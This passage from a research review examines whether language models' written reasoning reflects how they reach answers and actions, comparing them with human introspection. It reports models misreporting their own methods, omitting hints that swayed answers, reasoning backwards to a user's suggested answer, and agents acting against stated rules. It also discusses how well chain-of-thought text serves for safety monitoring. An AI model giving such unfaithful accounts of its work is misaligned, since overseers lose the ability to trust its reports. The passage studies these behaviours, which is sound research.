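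On a broad set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer from the beginning, well before the text indicated one. On difficult graduate science questions, the probe and the reader improved at nearly the same rate. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the reader's, where 0 means that the text reveals the answer as quickly as the internal activity does. The difference was 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the science questions for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS-120B. Much of the text on the easier exam questions therefore reads like deliberation about an answer the model has already reached.

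Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifted considerably. This seems to conflict with the many expressions of doubt that Scalena and colleagues found after the commitment boundary. But Boppana and colleagues compared whole responses, and got inconsistent results when they checked whether the internal shift happened at the same point as the words. So a model may write "wait" more often on problems where its answer is uncertain, even if not every "wait" marks a change of mind.

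Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of a model misreporting how it reached an answer. The paper traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the model estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another determined its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which it had not used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without them.

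That explanation came after the answer, so it was not a chain of thought. Anthropic also traced some reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. For the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it took the square root of 64, and its internal activity included that step. For the cosine of a large number, it described a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. In another version of the cosine problem, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8.

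The evidence that the model reasoned backwards is stronger than the evidence that it did no calculation. Suppressing its internal representations of 4 and 5 moved its output away from 0.8, so those representations evidently helped produce that answer. The method may have missed a calculation, because it captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts.

### What follows from an unfaithful chain

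Some researchers conclude that the text is the wrong place to look for a model's reasoning. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) considers three explanations of why chains of thought help: the written steps might produce the improvement, internal states might produce it while the text shows only part of the process, or extra computation might help regardless of the text's content.

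Wang regards internal states as the best default explanation of a model's reasoning. The answer can sometimes be read from them before it appears in the text, and altering a few of them can improve reasoning without any chain of thought. Extra computation alone doesn't explain why those particular states matter. Wang accepts, though, that the written steps can be essential when a system forces the answer to depend on them, and that many experiments changed the text and the amount of computation together. Experiments that separated the two could overturn this view. Text and internal states are also not fully separate, because everything the model writes becomes input to its later internal states.

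Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, object to calling the text a model produces before its answer "thinking". One piece of their evidence comes from models trained to find paths through mazes. The training data included the steps of a standard search algorithm, but for some models the researchers swapped the steps between mazes, so they were unrelated to the maze being solved. Accuracy stayed high when all the steps were swapped, but fell when swapped and correct steps were mixed. Accuracy seems to have depended more on the steps following a consistent pattern than on whether they made sense.

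*Beyond Semantics* (2025) likewise argues that the text can improve performance without meaning anything to its reader, and advises against relying on it to monitor models where safety is critical. The maze experiment shows that meaningless text can help, but not that the text of a general reasoning model is meaningless. Changing the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's early reasoning, for example, often changed its answer. Kambhampati and colleagues' warning about monitoring is easier to accept, because they found in a study that seeing the reasoning, or a summary of it, made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

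Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that written reasoning can omit a hint and still be accurate about the rest, because an explanation compresses a complicated process. In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of chains of thought did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. But replacing those chains with dots often changed the answer again, so the chains had contributed to it.

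They also separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain:

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c) \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, $x$ is the question, $x_h$ is the question with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ are the chains written without and with the hint. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a 10% probability when there is no hint. Adding the hint but keeping the old chain raises this to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Leaving out the hint but using the chain written with it raises the probability from 10% to 50%, an indirect effect of 40 points. Zaman and Srivastava found significant indirect effects for the professor hint on every task with all three small models, even though the chains didn't mention the professor.

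Their argument from repeated sampling is weaker. They generated many chains for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts would mention the hint. For one model given the professor hint, this reached nearly 0.9 with 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that single chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a 13% chance of mentioning the hint on each attempt would give almost the same figure ($1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$), and someone reading a single chain would usually see no mention of the hint. The judge model in these experiments was also poor at recognising mentions of hints, although the replacement test's results held when the researchers kept only chains with none of the hint's wording.

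The two sides disagree partly because one tests whether the written reasoning helps produce the answer, and the other tests whether it reports what influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava show that a chain of thought can help produce an answer without mentioning the hint. But a reader still can't learn from that chain whether the professor's opinion affected the answer.

### People misreport their reasons too

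A model that explains its answer unfaithfully may still resemble a person, because people also misreport the reasons for their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) collects the classic evidence. In one study, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost all denied its influence when asked directly.

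Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Norman Maier that closely resembles a hint test. People had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to reach at the same time. When they were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Typically, they soon thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint, even after persistent questioning.

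Experiments on choice blindness go further by replacing what the person chose. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected face, and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately on 13% of these trials, and on no more than 26% when suspicions expressed later are counted. On the rest, people explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

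The effect also occurs with opinions that matter more to people. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) reversed two of each person's answers on a survey of moral attitudes, and 69% of the 160 participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own.

Critics of these findings include Ericsson and Simon, who thought such studies did not meet the conditions they had set for reliable verbal reports. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) proposed that the shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and tended to prefer the latest pair if it seemed no worse than the others. If so, a shopper who mentioned the quality of the last pair gave a real reason and left out only why the last pair had an advantage. Zaman and Srivastava defend models in much the same way.

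### Whether the two failures have the same cause

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people often can't observe what caused their choices, so they give reasons that seem plausible. Their best evidence is that outsiders who only hear about the situation tend to suggest the same reasons as the people who were in it. If people had special access to the causes of their choices, their explanations should be better than an outsider's.

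Researchers have asked the same question about language models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results as mixed. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second to predict the first model's behaviour from examples. The first model did better, which suggests that it could use information unavailable to an outside observer. But Song and colleagues found no such advantage when models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities.

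Claude's account of carrying the 1 fits Nisbett and Wilson's explanation well, since it is what an outsider would guess. It also fails the modest standard in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), which requires a suitable causal connection between a self-report and the state it describes. In both people and the model, one process seems to produce the answer and another the explanation. But the model learned its explanations from human writing, so it may have copied how people explain themselves without sharing whatever stops them from observing their own thinking.

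The other failures look less alike. A person in a choice-blindness experiment saw the chosen face moments earlier and either forgot it or didn't compare it with the photograph in their hand. A model keeps nothing between calls, so if someone changes its earlier answer in the transcript, the new call has no memory of the original to compare it with. The model could detect the change only by solving the question again and getting a different answer.

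In a hint test, by contrast, the hint remains in the prompt, so forgetting can't explain why the model leaves it out. Models often mention the hint in their reasoning but omit it from their reply, which suggests that the information was available. Training is a likelier cause, because it usually rewards correct answers and gives little or no reward for accurately describing how the model found them.

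The timing also differs. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers explained a choice they had already made, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can change it, so it is closer to thinking aloud. A fairer comparison would give people Young's questions and hints, ask them to think aloud, and count how often they mention a hint that changed their answer. People would have an obvious motive not to mention a stolen answer key, the hint most often acknowledged in the models' reasoning.

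## Do an agent's actions follow its written reasoning?

An agent can go wrong at two points between its reasoning and its action. In the spreadsheet run, the model might write that the formula stops one row short and then decide to leave it alone, so the decision wouldn't follow from the reasoning. Or it might decide to repair the formula but output a tool call that overwrites the wrong cell, so the action wouldn't follow from the decision. Someone who only compared the reasoning with the final spreadsheet couldn't tell these failures apart. A hint test wouldn't distinguish them either, because it checks only whether the reasoning mentions an influence.

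### A poker table with a fixed rule

Yufeng Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, examined the two steps separately in a simulated game of Texas Hold'em poker, with language models as the players. A player's equity is the chance that their hand will win. The pot odds are the share of the final pot that they would have to pay to stay in:

$$\text{pot odds} = \frac{c}{P + c}$$

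Here $c$ is the number of chips needed to call (match the current bet) and $P$ is the number already in the pot. If calling takes 20 chips and the pot holds 100, the pot odds are 0.167, so calling gains chips on average if the hand wins more than one time in six.

Wang gave the agents a rule: fold if the equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. Before acting, the agents had to write their equity estimate, the pot odds, the rule and their decision on four labelled lines.

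In one logged hand, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 put the equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and restated the rule correctly. The threshold for raising was therefore 0.217, so the rule clearly implied a raise. Haiku stated that it would call because the hand had only marginal strength against several opponents, and it did call. Its action matched its stated decision, which contradicted the rule and numbers it had just written down.

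Actions almost always matched the labelled decision. They contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, although 38% of DeepSeek's responses had no usable label. The earlier step was less reliable. Wang sorted the decisions that differed from the rule's correct result by their cause:

| Cause of the error | Haiku | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
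|---|---|---|
| Estimated equity wrong by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Rule misapplied to reasonable estimates | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Too close to the threshold to classify | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Misapplied rules made up 11.3% of Haiku's fully labelled decisions but only 3.1% of DeepSeek's, so this failure isn't a general property of agents.

### When researchers have to guess the decision

The second step looked much worse when Wang ignored the labels and used a program to find the decision in the free text. Haiku's actions then appeared to contradict its decisions in 26.4% of cases, and Gemini's in 22.0%. Most of these apparent contradictions were parsing errors. The program searched for phrases such as "best to call" and took the last one it found, but a player thinking through a hand mentions several options, and the last is often not the one chosen. The program also found no decision at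 all in about half of Haiku's responses.

The same problem affects research on agents that operate phones. In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) counted how often an agent's reasoning implied the correct action but the agent did something else. This was more common than the reverse (a correct action after wrong reasoning) in 14 of 18 combinations of model and test. The largest model they tested, which has 72 billion weights, still did this in more than 10% of steps. However, they used another model to infer the intended action from the reasoning, and that model also saw the screenshot, so it could have worked out the correct action from the screen when the reasoning was vague.

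*PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this uncertainty by checking only plans specific enough for fixed rules to compare with the action. For example, a plan to tap something had to include its exact coordinates. The action matched the plan in 83.7% of these cases. In one mismatch, the agent reasoned about tapping a visible "+" button, but its command launched an app. In another, the agent planned to swipe down, but its command moved the finger up. That may be a confusion of terms, since a page scrolls down when the finger moves up.

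Agents turn their written reasoning into actions less reliably on a phone screen than at a poker table. In poker, the agent only has to repeat one of a few words it has just written, whereas a phone agent has to convert a description into a command with the right type and position. Cai and colleagues trained an agent to correct the command without changing a good plan. This raised the match between reasoning and action to 89.7% and the share of phone tasks completed from 60.3% to 69.0%. People also press the wrong button occasionally, but someone who meant to tap "+" would more likely miss it slightly than open an app.

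### Is the caution at the poker table human?

In 99.5% of the 218 decisions where Haiku misapplied a rule, it was too cautious, calling, checking or folding when the rule implied a raise. Few of these decisions were close. On average, the equity Haiku wrote down was 0.19 above the threshold for raising. Wang argues that an agent that couldn't compare two numbers would make mistakes in both directions, and concludes that hedging language such as "marginal strength" was overriding the rule. When instructed to apply the rule mechanically, without remarking on the quality of the hand, Haiku misapplied it in 6.8% of decisions, down from 13.9%. Nearly all of the remaining errors were still too cautious.

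This resembles human risk aversion, in which people prefer a sure amount to a gamble that is worth more on average. But the rule probably explains part of the pattern. If nobody has bet, staying in costs nothing, so the pot odds are zero and the rule requires a raise with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning. Almost any departure from such an aggressive rule will look cautious. Pot odds also only help a player decide whether to call or fold, not whether to raise, and a good player might have called in the logged hand too. Haiku may have been following ordinary poker advice from its training text instead of the rule.

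The mechanical instruction required the agent to raise even with a weak-looking hand. That should reduce the errors whatever caused them, so it doesn't help distinguish between these explanations.

A more informative experiment would use a rule that makes the agent fold too often, such as folding unless the equity is at least 0.2 above the pot odds. A risk-averse agent should follow this rule easily, while an agent relying on ordinary poker advice should break it by calling. Researchers could also vary the stakes. Wang's players started every hand with a fresh 10,000 chips, so a loss had no lasting effect. People's attitudes to risk depend on how much they could win or lose, and they often gamble to avoid a loss even when they would play safe with a gain. If an agent's attitude to risk changed in the same ways, and people given the same rule and hands broke the rule as the agent did, the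 evidence for human-like risk aversion would be much stronger.

### Knowing and doing in other tasks

Researchers often call such failures the knowing-doing gap. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that writes a correct program for solving a problem but doesn't follow the program's steps when asked to solve the problem directly. A scaffold can avoid this by running the program.

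*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measured the gap between models' reasoning and their actions using slot machines. The models had to score each machine by combining its average payout with a bonus for having been tried less often, then play the machine with the highest score. The researchers counted a model as knowing what to do if its written calculation favoured the right machine, and counted its choice as greedy if it instead played the best machine it had already tried. Deb and Krishnan (2026) report in *STOCKTAKE* that the rationale was correct for 87% of decisions, yet the models still chose greedily instead of playing the machine they had just worked out. This measure compares the calculation with the action, so it doesn't show which of the two steps failed.

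Deb and Krishnan studied the gap over a longer task. Agents managed an importer's stock for 26 weeks while hidden problems came and went, such as a congested port or a failing supplier. Each week, the agent had to write what it believed was happening before it could place an order. Its skill score was

$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{base}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{base}} - C_{\text{ref}}}$$

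where each $C$ is a total cost. The baseline is a simple ordering rule that ignores all signs of trouble. The reference is a program that gets the same weekly information as the agent and calculates the probability of each hidden problem. In one run, the baseline cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so Claude's skill was 0.26.

Each of the four models named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. Their average skill varied much more: 0.62 for GPT-5.4, 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 5, −0.13 for Grok 4.5 and −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A negative score means that the agent did worse than it would have by ignoring the signs of trouble. The agents may have fallen short of the reference program partly because they received only a description in words, while the program had the exact probabilities of each problem starting and ending.

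In two logged failures, the model diagnosed the problem correctly but then made a bad ordering decision. Claude recognised that a port was blocked, then decided that it didn't need to order because 104 units were already on their way. Those units were stuck behind the blockage. It ordered nothing, just as it had decided, and ended the run with four weeks of empty shelves. DeepSeek responded to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 units, although it was selling about 20 a week and already had 117 in transit.

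These errors also go in opposite directions, which makes a general bias towards caution unlikely. GPT-5.4 often did too little. In 87% of the runs with a spike in freight prices, it never used the free option of fixing its rate. Claude spent too much on air freight in the runs where it did worse than the baseline. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found caution in medical decisions too, where models sometimes named the right cancer treatment and then asked for more information instead of recommending it. The gap between knowledge and decision ranged from 3.1% to 9.1%, and the most decisive model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the smallest. But Gemini's decisions were often wrong, and a wrong treatment usually does more harm than another consultation, so some of this hesitation may be sensible.

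People also fail to do what they know they should. But a smoker who knows he should quit usually has a competing desire, whereas Claude seems to have overlooked what its own diagnosis implied about the stock in transit. There is some evidence that the orders themselves resemble human ones more closely. Deb and Krishnan cite AIM-Bench, an earlier test in which language models showed human-like biases when managing stock, such as exaggerating swings in demand.

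### Keeping track of locked files

Researchers can intervene on an agent's reasoning much as they do on a chain of thought that leads to an answer. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, did this with a small file system. The agent has to move every unlocked log file into an archive and never touch a locked one. At the start, it sees which files are locked. Later, a background job occasionally switches a file's lock and outputs the file's name, but not whether it is now locked. If `beta.log` starts locked and the job switches it twice, it is locked again, and the agent has to work this out from the record.

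Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete a locked file in 22.8% of its attempts. When it reasoned before each command, the rate was 1.4% to 2.3%, depending on how much earlier text stayed in the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. Both models are small by current standards, at about 8 and 9 billion weights, but reasoning also reduced the errors of every other Qwen3 model tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights.

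Most of the benefit came from reasoning at the moment of action. In eight-turn runs, keeping the earlier reasoning in the prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's error rate by only another 0.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. But in sixteen-turn runs, keeping it lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

Notes from earlier turns helped an agent that didn't reason, as long as they were still correct. When a note recorded a file as unlocked and the background job then locked it, Qwen3-8B without reasoning moved the file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 without the notes. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, argue that a flawed step in an agent's reasoning is more dangerous than one in a single answer, because the agent may store it and act on it repeatedly. Here, the stored notes misled the agent even though they were accurate when it wrote them.

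Fresh reasoning reduced the mistakes from 31 to 21. In all 21, the job had also switched the same file's lock earlier in the run, so the agent may have confused the two announcements. In a rerun, numbering the announcements reduced the mistakes from 26 to 13. A person tracking several switches from memory might make the same mistake and benefit from the same numbering, but the agent had the whole record in its prompt.

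Mouseli and Moayedi next tested whether the benefit came from the content of the reasoning or just from having more text. They took 400 saved histories for each model and put different text before the next command. The table shows the share of attempts that targeted a locked file. Each figure is based on 25 to 128 attempts.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 40% |
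| A row of dots as long as the reasoning | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning from an unrelated run | 82% | 40% |
| An accurate table of every file's lock and location | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

The most surprising result is that the agent often moved a file that the table of locks listed as locked, even though the table contained all the facts it needed in one place. Reasoning must therefore do more than supply the facts; it seems to connect them to what the agent is allowed to do next.

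### Reasoning from another history

For a stricter test, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked. They had the model write its reasoning for each history separately, then swapped the two pieces of reasoning.

With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in none of 114 pairs. With the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the file in 43, although its history still showed that the file was locked. The same reasoning led to a move in 45 pairs when the file really was unlocked, so the history made almost no difference once the reasoning was held constant. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in none of 104 pairs with its own reasoning, and in 41 with the reasoning written for the unlocked version.

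The results differed more between models when the background job had switched the file's lock once since the start. Qwen3-8B again followed the swapped reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it used its own reasoning. The swap hardly changed Qwen3.5-9B's actions, but that model rarely moved the file in either version when using its own reasoning, so swapping could make little difference.

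Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a similar dependence in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which had to collect a key and reach a goal on a grid. They combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, then made the model choose an action immediately. On average, the model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the action that matched the reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the action that matched the prompt.

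Adding one sentence to the reasoning could change the model's choice of action. Partway through the reasoning, Okcu and colleagues inserted a statement that the model's second-choice action was correct. If the model had given less than a 70% probability to the action it took without the insertion, it always switched. At 95% or more, it still switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

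They also report three examples in which the agent walked into a wall even though the model correctly answered that the way was blocked. They asked about the wall in a separate call, so the answer was not part of the text that led to the move.

### Decisions that form before the text

Other experiments suggest that the agent has sometimes partly made its decision before it writes anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes on the internal activity of two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, to predict whether the model would call a tool. Before the first word of reasoning, a probe scored above 0.9 on both sets of questions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect on the decision, because some requests obviously match an available tool, and a person could often predict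 the decision from the request alone.

The researchers then altered the models' internal activity to push them towards or away from using a tool. The strongest push changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the questions. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Normally, the model explained that it couldn't play music. When pushed towards using the tool, it reasoned that the user might want the volume tool, then set the volume to 100.

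Such invented justifications were common when the push made a model use a tool, and they resemble the explanations people gave for a face they hadn't chosen. But the model's justification came before its action and may have helped produce it. Esakkiraja and colleagues kept up the push while the model was writing, so part of the effect could have come through the changed text. The results for Qwen3-4B fit this. On one set of questions, the strongest push towards a tool changed 62% of decisions when the model reasoned and 29% when it didn't. Reasoning made the model easier to push, even though it gave the model a chance to notice that the tool was unsuitable.

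An agent's actions can also fail to reflect its model's internal activity. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that this activity can indicate that the model needs a tool even when the agent goes on without one.

These findings are compatible with the swap experiments, because an early internal tendency can influence the reasoning, which can then influence the action. Replacing the text midway shows that the text affects what happens from that point on, but it doesn't show what led the model to write the original text.

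### Why an agent can depend on its text without thinking like a person

The swap experiments show that an agent's written reasoning is part of what causes its actions, so the text is worth reading for anyone who wants to anticipate or correct the agent. They provide much less evidence about how the agent produces or uses the text. A simple program that reads a text file and carries out the last command in it would pass every swap test, because its actions would depend completely on the text, but nobody would say that it thinks like a person.

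In one experiment, Mouseli and Moayedi edited the model's finished reasoning to reverse explicit statements about whether a file was locked, and left everything else alone. The edit changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair. In one edited text, `alpha.log` was "unlocked" but still marked as a file not to touch, and the agent left it alone. It apparently acted on the plan at the end of the reasoning without checking it against the facts above. A careful person would probably notice the contradiction, though someone in a hurry might also skip to the last line of their notes. Mouseli and Moayedi point out that they made the edit after the model had formed its plan, so those facts could still have mattered while it was writing.

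Training can also change how closely an agent follows its written reasoning. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) inserted a plausible but wrong argument before each of 400 choices between actions in household tasks. The original model followed the argument in 81.75% of cases, and a version trained to judge which of two actions is better followed it in 28.25%. The trained model still used its own reasoning to some extent, since its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 80.75% without that reasoning. Because training can change this tendency so much, it probably isn't evidence of a fixed way that language models think, whether humanlike or not.

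None of these experiments recorded people doing the same tasks. The file-lock task would be a good place to start because it is short and easy to learn. Researchers could give people the same record of events and notes from another run, then count how often they followed the notes, checked the record or noticed that the notes and record didn't match. If people checked the record more often when the notes looked suspicious and the agent didn't, people and the agent would be using written reasoning differently, even if they moved the same files on most turns.

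## Self-monitoring: model reasoning beside people thinking aloud

People who think aloud often comment on their own progress. They recheck a sum, notice that they have lost track of their reasoning, or admit that they don't know enough to continue. Reasoning models write similar remarks. To find out whether these remarks appear in the same circumstances, researchers need people and models to solve the same problems. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) had them do this in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. Their November 2026 revision has far more human data than the original.

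Most of Li and colleagues' material has no human counterpart. It consists of 192,212 reasoning traces: 169,552 from 16 text models, 4,660 from an audio model, and 18,000 curated traces for image problems. They count the curated traces as an eighteenth model, although some were written from templates and then refined by other models.

To compare the models with people, Li and colleagues wrote 30 problems that need no specialist knowledge. Ten are story problems, which put a calculation in a short story. Ten ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten are case analyses with several parties and no single right answer. Psychologists call story problems well-structured, because the goal and method are clear, and case analyses ill-structured. The researchers recruited 240 people online, who solved an average of 5.7 problems each while thinking aloud. This gave 1,346 usable transcripts. Fifteen of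 the text models solved each problem once, which gave 450 traces.

### From a transcript to a graph

Li and colleagues look for 28 elements of reasoning, which they collected from cognitive science and arranged with the help of Marr's levels.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of valid reasoning | 4 | Logical coherence; compositionality (building complex ideas from simpler ones) |
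| Meta-cognitive controls | 5 | Self-awareness, context awareness, strategy selection, goal management, evaluation |
| Ways of organising knowledge | 7 | Sequential, hierarchical, causal, spatial |
| Operations | 12 | Selective attention, verification, backtracking, forward chaining (reasoning from known facts towards the goal) |

Verification means checking a particular step. Evaluation means judging whether the whole approach is working.

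In one diagnosis problem, a close friend takes a day or two to answer your texts but is attentive in person and active on social media. You have started to feel hurt and must work out what is happening and what to do. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labelled the answers. For each element, it marked the passages that show the element and scored it 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present).

One participant spoke 285 words. They began with the idea that the two friends have different communication styles, which GPT-4.1 labelled selective attention. It labelled the remark that the friend's social media activity makes the silence feel personal as context awareness, and "timely texting is important to me" as self-awareness. The participant said they would talk to the friend calmly and, if it still hurt, reconsider whether the friendship was meeting their needs, which GPT-4.1 labelled evaluation.

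A program then turns the labelled passages into a graph, with each element as a point and three kinds of link. NEXT joins a passage to the one that follows it, so the four passages above form a chain from selective attention to evaluation. PARALLEL joins passages that cover nearly the same text, for example if their start and end positions differ by no more than 20 characters in total. CONTAINS applies when at least 80% of one passage lies inside another. If the context-awareness passage ran from character 100 to 300 and a causal-reasoning passage ran from 200 to 310, CONTAINS would link them because 91% of the second lies inside the first.

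Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, reached the same diagnosis in 744 words. It set a goal, broke down the situation "the user described", and noted that the friend behaved differently in person and by text. The participant spoke as the person who was hurt, while the model wrote as someone else's adviser. Post-training for conversations with users could explain this difference, and it would lower a model's score for self-awareness whether or not the model tracks its own limits.

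GPT-4.1 may also label speech and text differently, even though Li and colleagues refined its instructions using two people's labels for a pilot set of transcripts from 18 participants. A written "let me verify this" is easier to recognise than a half-finished spoken remark.

### What the traces contain

Longer traces contain more elements, and the models' were longer, with a median of 475 words compared with 326 for people. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted each score $s$ for the number of words $w$ in the trace:

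$$s' = s \times \frac{\log 368}{\log w}$$

Here 368 is the median length of all the traces, in words. A score of 2 becomes 1.79 for the 744-word answer about the friend and 2.09 for the 285-word one.

Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, and the models had higher average scores on 25 of the 28. One of the largest differences was in sequential organisation, where models scored 1.82 and people 1.09. People scored higher on context awareness (0.62 compared with 0.51) and slightly higher on self-awareness (0.86 compared with 0.80). Spatial organisation was almost absent from both.

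People probably took more reasoning steps than they said aloud. Ericsson and Simon's account implies that people don't voice well-practised steps, which could explain why most elements appear less often in speech. Li and colleagues argue that this makes the two exceptions more notable. But someone talking into a recorder for a researcher may also feel invited to comment on their own feelings and abilities, which could raise those two scores.

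### When the answer is wrong

The overall difference in self-awareness between models and people was small, but it was larger in wrong answers. Models scored slightly higher than people in correct answers, but in wrong answers their self-awareness fell while people's rose a little.

| Average score | People, correct | People, wrong | Models, correct | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | about 1.77 |
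| Self-awareness | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | about 0.54 |
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Evaluation | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

When people answered wrongly, their reasoning usually lost coherence too. Meta-cognitive controls made up 25% of the total score in wrong answers, compared with 17% in correct ones. Much of the increase came from participants saying, for example, that they weren't good at this type of problem. A listener would often have had some warning that the answer was unreliable.

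A model's text stays almost as coherent when the answer is wrong, so a reader who relies on coherence will miss most failures. Missing checks are a better warning sign. Verification made up roughly 2.9% of the total score in the models' correct traces and 0.8% in their wrong ones, a 71% drop. The share for evaluation fell by 44%. People also checked fewer steps when they went wrong, so models differ from people here in degree.

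GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was correct by comparing it with a reference answer, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for problems without a verifiable solution. For the slow-texting friend, a wrong answer is therefore one that GPT-4.1 considered worse than Claude's. GPT-4.1 judged 836 of the human answers wrong and 507 correct, while the published averages imply that it judged about four in five of the models' answers correct. It also scored the coherence of the same transcripts, so a rambling but sensible answer could be marked down for both correctness and coherence. This would exaggerate the link between incoherence and failure in people.

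The comparison also mixes different types of problem. Models check their steps much less in case analyses than in story problems. If they also fail case analyses more often, wrong traces will contain fewer checks on average, even if correct and wrong traces for the same problem contain equally many. To rule this out, Li and colleagues would need to compare the number of checks in correct and wrong traces for each problem.

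### When there is no fixed method

Both groups used fewer elements on ill-structured problems than on well-structured ones, by 41% for people and 26% for models. The elements that changed were not all the same:

| Change in score from story problems to case analyses | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Goal management | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Self-awareness | +0.12 | −0.16 |
| Verification | −0.16 | −0.76 |
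| Evaluation | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Context awareness | +0.66 | +0.79 |
| Strategy selection | +0.52 | +0.67 |
| Sequential organisation | −0.49 | −0.41 |

When a problem offered no fixed procedure, people kept slightly closer track of their goals and limits, while models tracked theirs less closely. Models also did much less checking. Li and colleagues conclude that human self-monitoring increases with uncertainty, whereas a model's depends on whether an answer can be verified. Training on problems with checkable answers is a plausible cause, and research priorities may contribute. Of the 1,598 papers that Li and colleagues collected, 54% dealt with verification in their design and only 13% with self-awareness, although the sample was not representative.

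This conclusion doesn't apply to every kind of self-management. Context awareness and strategy selection are also meta-cognitive controls, and both increased more in models than in people. The models mainly lost the checking of steps and progress.

An earlier abstract of *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, based on 54 human traces, reported a "fundamental misalignment" in which models narrow to rigid sequential processing on ill-structured problems. The larger sample in the revision overturned this claim, with sequential organisation falling by similar amounts in models and people.

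All 15 models in the human comparison have public weights and at most 70 billion parameters, and none ran inside a scaffold. The results therefore describe what such models write on their own. A complete agent might check more or less than these models do, and its checks could come from a separate component, such as the Monitor in the Modular Agentic Planner.

### Solving before representing the problem

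To summarise many graphs at once, Li and colleagues build a small graph of up to seven elements. For the typical one, they start with the element that most often comes first and repeatedly follow the most common link. For the successful one, they choose the elements and links most strongly associated with correct answers. They measure the association with normalised pointwise mutual information:

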